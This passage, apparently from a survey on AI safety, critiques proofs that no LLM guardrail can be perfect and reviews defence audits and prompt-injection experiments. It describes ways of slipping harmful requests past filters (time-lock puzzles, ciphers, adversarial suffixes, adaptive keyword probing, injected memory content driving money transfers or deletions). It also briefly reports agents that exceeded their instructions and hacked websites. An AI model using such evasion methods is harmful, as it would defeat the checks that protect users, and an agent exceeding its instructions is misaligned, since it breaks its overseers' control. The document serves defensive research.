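Every guarantee described so far leaves out some attacks, some kinds of harm or some useful answers. Several researchers have published proofs that this is unavoidable because no guardrail can be perfect, but that claim is false if taken literally. Nobody can jailbreak a chatbot that answers every message with "I can't help with that", or get a forbidden answer from a museum's chatbot that only displays answers from a list of 200 the staff have approved. Both are perfectly guarded, although the first is useless and the second has limited uses. A correct proof must therefore either include a premise that excludes such systems or reach a narrower conclusion.

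### An argument from incompleteness

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules of a very general kind leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, applies a later version of this theorem to guardrails and concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy". Vassilev works at NIST, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

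In the proof, let T be the statement that every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof of it.

1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The guardrail blocks infinitely many prompts, so T is true for infinitely many of them.
2. Suppose the checker can verify T for at least one blocked prompt. Then somebody can write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
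3. That program consists of a fixed part, say 50,000 bits, plus the number n. If n is a million, writing it takes about 20 bits.
4. A program of about 50,020 bits therefore prints a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify T for any blocked prompt.

The argument is sound, but it concerns how briefly a program can describe a prompt, not whether the prompt gets past the guardrail. The guardrail already blocks every prompt in the proof. The definitions don't represent harmful prompts that the guardrail misses, so the theorem cannot show that any exist. For example, a chatbot that refuses everything satisfies all the premises, so the theorem holds for its guardrail even though no prompt gets past it.

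Vassilev also argues informally that a finite set of rules cannot cover the limitless ways of hiding harmful intent in language. But a single rule can sort infinitely many cases correctly, as checking the last digit does for even and odd numbers. The success of jailbreaks written in ordinary prose suggests that the ambiguity of language is a real problem for guardrails, but that conclusion comes from experience, not from Gödel's theorem.

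A second version of the theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to some length. In one case of its proof, T is false for every blocked prompt, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker does not verify T. But a checker is working correctly when it does not verify a false statement. More basically, only finitely many prompts fit within a length limit, so once somebody has settled which ones are harmful, a table of correct verdicts would be a perfect guardrail. The table would be too large to build, but incompleteness alone cannot rule it out.

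Having infinitely many prompts and only finitely many rules therefore does not make a bypass unavoidable. Repairing the argument would require defining which outputs or prompts are forbidden independently of what the guardrail blocks, then showing that no program can tell them apart from the rest.

### Policies that no program can decide

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers guards that filter a model's outputs. A policy is a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard is a program that passes or blocks each output. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. The paper assumes that the model can produce any finite string. An exact guard then exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every string whether the policy forbids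 it.

If the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether it forbids any given string, the guard can run that algorithm. Conversely, an exact guard provides such an algorithm. Given a string, the algorithm searches for a prompt that can make the model produce it, then checks the guard's decision. The search always ends because the model can produce every string.

Whether perfection is possible therefore depends on the policy:

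| Policy | Does an exact guard exist? |
|---|---|
| No output contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| No output is a false statement about whole-number arithmetic | No |
| No output is a program that would ever delete a file | No |
| No output is a program that deletes a file within its first million steps | Yes, by running the program for that long |

The third policy is undecidable because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, we can write a second one that silently runs the first and then deletes a file. The second program deletes a file exactly when the first one stops, so an exact guard for this policy would solve the halting problem.

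For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, adding a finite list of corrections would turn it into an algorithm that decides the policy. A sound guard, which never allows a forbidden output, must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones. A guard that chooses its verdicts partly at random is still wrong at least half the time on some output.

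A guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely in practice. If a finite collection of outputs makes up 99.9% of what a model produces, a guard that passes only the permitted members of that collection is sound, and it blocks a permitted output at most 0.1% of the time. Amer and colleagues prove that such a guard exists for every policy, although if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can build the guard for every collection. Their theorem therefore sets no minimum on the average error rate, and they state that it does not show that guardrails are ineffective.

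The theorem also doesn't apply if the model's outputs have a maximum length, as real outputs do. An exact guard then exists in principle, although for an undecidable policy no general method can construct it from the length limit. Finally, the theorem concerns guards that classify text before anyone uses it. A monitor on an agent can exactly enforce a ban on named actions, such as the mail assistant's address rule, if it can observe and block every action. It doesn't have to predict what a program will eventually do, because it can check each action when the program attempts it.

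Harm to people is harder to fit into this framework. Amer and colleagues prove a result about messages that lead a recipient to a harmful action, but they assume a recipient that carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They note that the result is "not a theorem about persuasion".

### Filters that are much weaker than the model

Even if an exact guard exists, it may be too slow to use. Developers want filters that use much less compute than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no such filter can be reliable.

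The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator multiplies two secret primes p and q to get n, and picks a number r. The solution is the result of starting with r and squaring t times, modulo n. Anyone without the primes apparently has to do every squaring in turn, but the creator can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2ᵗ modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

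For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solution is 2¹⁰²⁴ mod 77. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the creator only has to compute 2⁴ = 16. A solver needs ten squarings to get the same answer. If t were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, but the creator could still finish in a few thousand steps.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that decrypting it requires the puzzle's solution. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
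2. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose its words. The attacker runs it with the disguised request in place of those bits, so the resulting prompt looks innocent.
3. The model works out the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle and obeys the request.
4. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one, so it must treat both alike.

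The theorem requires that the filter accept innocent prompts with high probability and that those prompts be varied enough to hide a request. It therefore does not apply to a filter that refuses everything or one that accepts only a short list of approved questions. It also assumes that nobody can solve the puzzle much faster, which has not been proved.

The proof shows only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues built theirs to search the wording of its prompts for hidden puzzles, which ordinary models do not do. They acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. The history of random oracles supports them, since contrived counterexamples appeared long before a practical attack.

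Some evidence also suggests that the gap in ability between filters and models matters in practice. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers disguised harmful requests with a simple cipher. The filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok failed to decode the requests, but the models decoded and answered them. This shows that those filters were too weak at the time, but not that every practical filter would be.

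In its formal version, the theorem applies only to filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some ε below 1, where t is the model's running time. It therefore doesn't cover a filter that always uses a tenth of the model's computing power, once t is large enough. It also doesn't cover Anthropic's misuse check, in which the model assesses its own conversations, because the judge is as powerful as the model.

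Ball and colleagues prove a related result for filters that check answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. For the proof, they construct both the model and the definition of harm, under which an answer counts as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution. They note that such filters are easy to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise.

### Wrappers that change prompts smoothly

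Some defences rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that such a wrapper cannot have all of these properties at once:

- **Continuity:** similar prompts lead to similar rewritten prompts.
- **Preserved usefulness:** the wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- **Completeness:** every rewritten prompt has a harm score below a threshold.

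These proofs assume that the score varies continuously, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, which roughly means it has no gaps.

A one-dimensional example shows the main idea. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and a prompt is safe if its score is below the threshold of 0.5. The wrapper leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. If it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But 0.5 is not safe, so the wrapper is incomplete.

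A wrapper that replaces every prompt with the same harmless one is continuous and complete, but it does not preserve usefulness. A wrapper that leaves prompts below 0.5 alone and changes all others to 0 is complete and preserves usefulness, but it is not continuous. Ordinary blocklists are not continuous either, so the theorem does not cover them.

The basic theorem also doesn't show that much harm is unavoidable. In the example, a wrapper could replace every number above 0.5 with 0.5. It would be continuous, leave safe prompts alone and never let a score exceed the threshold. If real danger began only at 0.6, this wrapper would prevent all of it. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem has no harmful implications if behaviour at the threshold is benign. They also prove a stronger result, that a whole region stays above the threshold, but it holds only if the score rises steeply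 enough near the boundary compared with how much the wrapper can lower it.

A bigger difficulty is that text is discrete, so no prompt lies halfway between two prompts that differ by one token. Bhatt and colleagues show that any finite set of observed scores can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, and they apply the theorem to that function. But the point that the wrapper fails to fix may not correspond to any prompt, like the corners of the boxes that Kezins and colleagues drew inside their classifiers.

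They also prove a version that doesn't assume continuity. A complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Such a defence works by replacing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so this doesn't prevent it from being safe. The result only means that any system that detects attacks must check the prompt before the wrapper changes it.

Their experiments illustrate the same limits. They arranged prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid and scored 82 cells, of which 66 were unsafe. In a simulation, a discontinuous defence that could move each prompt up to eight steps across the grid left no unsafe cells. In the most informative test of the stronger theorem, a smooth defence left 68 cells unsafe, including all three that the theorem predicted. But the researchers designed that defence to move prompts almost at right angles to the direction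 that lowers the score fastest, so the test provides little evidence about defences that developers would use.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their theory in Lean, so its mathematics is less in doubt than its relevance to real guardrails. They warn against reading the theory as evidence that defence is futile.

### What rules out the trivial systems?

| Result | Why refusing everything is no counterexample | Why a fixed approved list is no counterexample |
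|---|---|---|
| Vassilev | The theorem proves nothing about bypasses | The same reason |
| Amer and colleagues | The guard must pass every permitted output | The list omits permitted outputs, unless the policy permits only the list |
| Ball and colleagues | The filter must accept most innocent prompts | Innocent prompts are too varied for the list |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Safe prompts must stay unchanged | The wrapper changes safe prompts that are not on the list |

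The proofs in the last three rows depend on a requirement of usefulness. None of the four results gives the failure rate of a deployed guardrail. The unsafe region in the stronger trilemma theorem could be tiny, and Ball and colleagues prove that troublesome models exist without estimating how common they are.

### How the news described the proofs

Most public accounts claimed more than the theorems prove. In June 2026 NIST announced that Vassilev's proof implied there would always be a way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules. Help Net Security repeated this claim in its headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences* was more careful, reporting that the study "suggests" fixed guardrails cannot provide complete protection. The error began in Vassilev's paper, which draws the broader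 conclusion from its theorem.

Help Net Security also presents measured attacks as support for the same conclusion, including one that fine-tuned GPT-4o and bypassed its protections in 57% of cases. These measurements are evidence about particular models and attacks, and they would be just as informative without the theorem.

Quanta Magazine concludes that the cryptographic results should hold for any filter-based system and "any future technologies". The theorem about prompt filters shows only that no method can produce a good, fast filter for every model. Good filters could still exist for most models, or for all the models that people use. The researchers encouraged the broader reading by describing in their paper the filtering of harmful inputs without access to the model's internals as impossible in principle.

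NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof, because the record of jailbreaks is reason enough to follow it. Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, regular guardrail updates, and preparation to limit the damage from a successful attack. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

### The restrictions that a guarantee needs

Proofs that no guardrail can be perfect help identify what a company must be leaving out when it promises that its guardrail blocks every harmful output of a general assistant, never blocks a harmless one, and withstands every attacker.

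To promise exact enforcement, a company needs a policy that a program can decide, such as a list of permitted recipients. If the company defines harm by what an output would eventually cause, it should expect errors or limit the outputs it covers. Because a real model's outputs have a length limit, an exact guard could exist even for such a policy, but the company would still have to build it and show that it works.

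If a filter uses much less compute than the model it protects, a guarantee about prompts has to exclude attackers' requests that the model can decode and the filter cannot. The company could instead restrict the form of prompts, use a stronger filter or examine the model itself. The guarantee for erase-and-check has a different restriction, since it covers only attacks that add a limited number of tokens.

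A guardrail can be sound for any policy if it may block permitted outputs, but blocking them makes it less useful. Amazon's logic-based guardrail, for example, made few wrong approvals partly because it approved few answers. Amer and colleagues add that blocking more is not automatically safer. A security tool that withholds an unfamiliar but permitted idea might leave its user unable to recognise a vulnerability.

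## How can a guarantee be stated so that it informs?

A buyer who reads only that a guardrail is "proven" cannot tell what restrictions the proof depends on. A more informative claim would specify the property the theorem proves, the system it applies to, and which parts of the claim rest on tests rather than proof.

### A signature that a guardrail ran

People who use an agent on someone else's server usually have to trust the developer's claim that it has a guardrail. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check. The developer runs the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the person renting the machine cannot secretly change.

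1. The developer loads a public program that contains the guardrail and passes the agent's messages and tool calls through it. The environment computes a hash of this program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The developer then loads the agent itself, which can remain private.
3. When the agent answers, the program computes another hash from the user's message and the answer. The environment signs both hashes with a key that the developer cannot reach.
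4. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published code and the conversation.

A valid signature ties one answer to one guardrail program. In simulated attacks, the check detected every change to the guardrail's code, the signed document or the answer. But in the chat demonstration, the hash covers the answer and not the user's message, so a dishonest developer could present a signed "yes" as the reply to a different question.

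Users have to trust Amazon, whose cloud service Jin and colleagues used, to compute the program's hash correctly and protect the signing key. They also have to trust any outside services the program calls. In the experiments, these included the guardrail's own classifier, Llama Guard 3, so the signature covered the code that sent text to the classifier but not the classifier itself. Finally, the public program must have no flaw that lets the private agent bypass the guardrail.

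The protection made the agent's responses and the guardrail's checks 25% to 38% slower. Jin and colleagues report an average delay of 34%, although their four measurements average about 30%. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a typical small one without the protection, but still only 19 cents per hour.

None of this makes the guardrail accurate. In the same tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe cases, and 41% of the cases it flagged were safe. Because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can also search for harmful answers it lets through and deliver them with a valid signature. Jin and colleagues write that their system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". An accurate notice to users might read: "The published guardrail checked this answer. In tests, it caught 54% of unsafe cases."

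### A checklist for deployers

Someone who knows that a guardrail runs still has to find out whether it works. Pratap and colleagues, who audited six jailbreak defences, recommend four steps, in this order:

1. Write down the assumption that the defence depends on. If its designers do not state one, reconstruct it from their explanation of why the defence works.
2. Do the arithmetic. Check, for example, whether the defence takes enough votes to certify anything.
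3. Measure harm as well as protection, by looking for cases in which attacks succeed more often with the defence than without it.
4. Test at least one family of multi-turn attacks, because results for single prompts did not predict results for conversations in the audit.

The first two steps require no experiments, so they are an easy way to reject a defence, but passing them is weak evidence in its favour. Semantic smoothing, for example, used seven reworded copies in the audit, one more than the minimum for a certificate based on votes, but attacks still succeeded 16% of the time.

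The checklist omits two important tests. One is how often a defence blocks harmless users, which the audit mostly did not measure. The other is how well the defence works against attackers who know about it. The attackers in the audit did not know which defence they faced. A later experiment suggests that deployers should run both tests.

### Two defences with no successful attacks

*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two ways of protecting an agent that stores outside content in its memory and can transfer money, send email or delete files. The approval-based defense blocked a risky action unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and it limited what each action could affect, for example with a list of permitted recipients. The prompt-based defense told the model to ignore commands in outside content and added a filter for words such as "transfer" and "delete".

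The test had 30 malicious scenarios, each with 12 variants of the attack, and 20 harmless scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if it had a real effect, such as deleting a file.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks in which the model proposed a risky action | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 49.2% | 20 of 20 |
| Approval-based | 0% | 49.7% | 20 of 20 |
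| Prompt-based | 0% | 23.3% | 0 of 20 |

With the approval-based defence, the model proposed the harmful action about half the time, and ordinary software blocked it. With the prompt-based defence, the model usually did not propose the action, or proposed it without details such as the recipient. The zero for the prompt-based defence depends on how a particular model responds to a particular instruction, so a different model or a more persuasive attack could change it.

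The approval-based zero also depends on nobody being able to forge the record of confirmations. Yin cites a similar system that stopped every attack while its records were intact but let 8.8% of attacks succeed when 10% of the confirmations were forged.

Yin also let attackers rewrite their prompts over seven rounds, but this did not separate the two mechanisms, because no attack succeeded against either the confirmation check alone or the instruction alone. Yin writes that "zero is an outcome, not a guarantee". Seeing the difference between the two defences requires knowing how each one works.

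The experiment was small, and Yin designed both the defences and the scenarios. The main results come from one model, although a second model also produced zero successes in the same cases. If the 12 variants of each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the experiment effectively had only 30 tests, and zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

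In Yin's further tests on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, 4.3% of 576 attacks succeeded without a defence, 1.9% with the prompt-based defence and 0.5% with the approval-based one. The gap between the two defences could be due to chance. In another set of 16 cases, one attack got past the prompt-based defence and none got past the approval-based one.

All three banking attacks that beat the approval-based defence changed a password. The software compared recipients with an approved list, but a password change has no recipient, so it passed the check. On AgentDojo's travel, office and messaging tasks, the defence made no clear difference to how often attacks succeeded.

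The difference in usefulness did not hold on the banking tasks either, where the prompt-based defence completed 87.7% of the user's tasks and the approval-based one 79.7%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that equal attack success rates can have different causes, but it does not reliably show how much either defence hinders harmless users in general. A developer who reports that no attack succeeded should also state what stopped the attacks and which tasks the test included.

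### Rewriting "provably stops jailbreaks"

Suppose a company uses this slogan to sell erase-and-check, which runs a filter on a prompt and on versions of it with the end deleted. Cullen and colleagues want people to present certificates as assurances tied to a specific threat model, size of change and kind of data. Kumar and colleagues published most of the information the company would need to present its certificate this way.

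| What the buyer needs to know | Erase-and-check with Llama 2 as its filter |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone who adds text to the end of a harmful request, however skilled |
| Limit | 20 added tokens |
| Filter | Llama 2, with instructions to label prompts but no special training |
| Harmful requests tested | 520 from AdvBench, of which the filter caught 92% |
| Cost to harmless users | False alarms on about 3% of 520 short prompts written by ChatGPT, and up to 21 runs of the filter per prompt |
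| Untested premise | The filter also recognises the requests that real attackers will make |

The company could then write:

> If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, our system flags it at least as often as its Llama 2 filter flags the request alone. The filter flagged 92% of 520 blunt requests from the AdvBench test set when nothing was added to them. The system also flags about 3% of short, harmless prompts. We have not tested whether the filter recognises other harmful requests, such as ones written as long stories or spread over several messages.

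Only the opening sentence comes from the theorem. The percentages are measurements, and the 92% is precise for these particular requests. Because Llama 2's answers vary, Kumar and colleagues sampled the requests 60,000 times, enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point.

An advertisement with room for only one sentence could use "Catches 92% of a standard set of harmful requests, whatever 20 tokens an attacker adds at the end." This leaves out the false alarms, but it no longer suggests that the product stops every jailbreak. The full version should appear next to it, not in separate documentation, where Amazon put the main limits of its logic-based guardrail.

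Buyers also need a sense of scale. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified distance of 2 means little to someone who doesn't know how far apart ordinary inputs are. A buyer who doesn't know what a token is can still understand that twenty tokens is about 15 English words, which is enough for a typical machine-generated suffix but much shorter than the role-play stories people share online.

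### How buyers and regulators treat such claims

There seems to be little public evidence about how buyers, auditors or people who write safety cases use formal guarantees for language model safeguards. Cullen and colleagues argue that papers on certification usually give practitioners too little detail to judge whether a method suits them, especially about the computing resources it needs. They also suggest that smaller organisations might satisfy an audit just by recording certificates. If so, a company could pass without anyone checking the assumptions behind them. However, Cullen and colleagues did not survey what auditors accept.

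David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, tells readers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to look for suppliers who understand how they reduce it. It also says that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This is sound advice about unqualified claims, but a supplier could still reasonably promise something narrower, such as that software will block every email to an unapproved address. The same article recommends safeguards that limit a system's actions in this way.

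Regulators have acted against false claims about AI products. In August 2026 the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026), finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 to settle charges that they had deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service. The case was not about a mathematical guarantee.

The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The incidents the Associated Press describes involve agents that exceeded their instructions and hacked websites, not overstated proofs.

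No prominent enforcement case seems to involve an overstated proof for a language model safeguard, though a less publicised one may exist. A regulator could probably bring such a case without finding an error in the mathematics, since a true theorem can still mislead.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Attackers can also use a list of premises to find where a guarantee ends. Someone who reads that erase-and-check covers 20 added tokens can try a longer suffix. Yin's results show that information about a defence can help attackers. The keyword filter on its own let through 20% of attacks at first, 47% after three rounds in which attackers learned why the system had blocked them, and 83% after seven rounds.

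Those attackers had no published list of premises and learned from the system's responses. Anyone who can use a product can do the same, so keeping the premises secret may delay attackers but not stop them. In the audit, the defences made little difference on average even against attackers who did not know about them. Buyers, however, may lack the time or skill to discover the premises themselves.

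The confirmation check still stopped every attack after Yin showed attackers the system's instructions and the list of blocked words. Disclosing the details of this kind of defence does little to weaken it. If a defence works only while attackers don't know its keywords, its guarantee depends on that secrecy, and buyers need to know this even if the company keeps the words confidential.

Companies can also disclose what a guarantee covers while withholding some details that would help an attacker, such as exact thresholds, certificates for individual inputs and the reasons for blocking a prompt. If they find a gap, such as the unchecked password changes, they can warn customers privately and publish the details after fixing it.

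Companies can check for more added tokens than they promise to protect against. For example, a company could promise protection against 20 added tokens while checking for 30, since Kumar and colleagues found that false alarms on short prompts stayed at about 3% or less with up to 30 token deletions.
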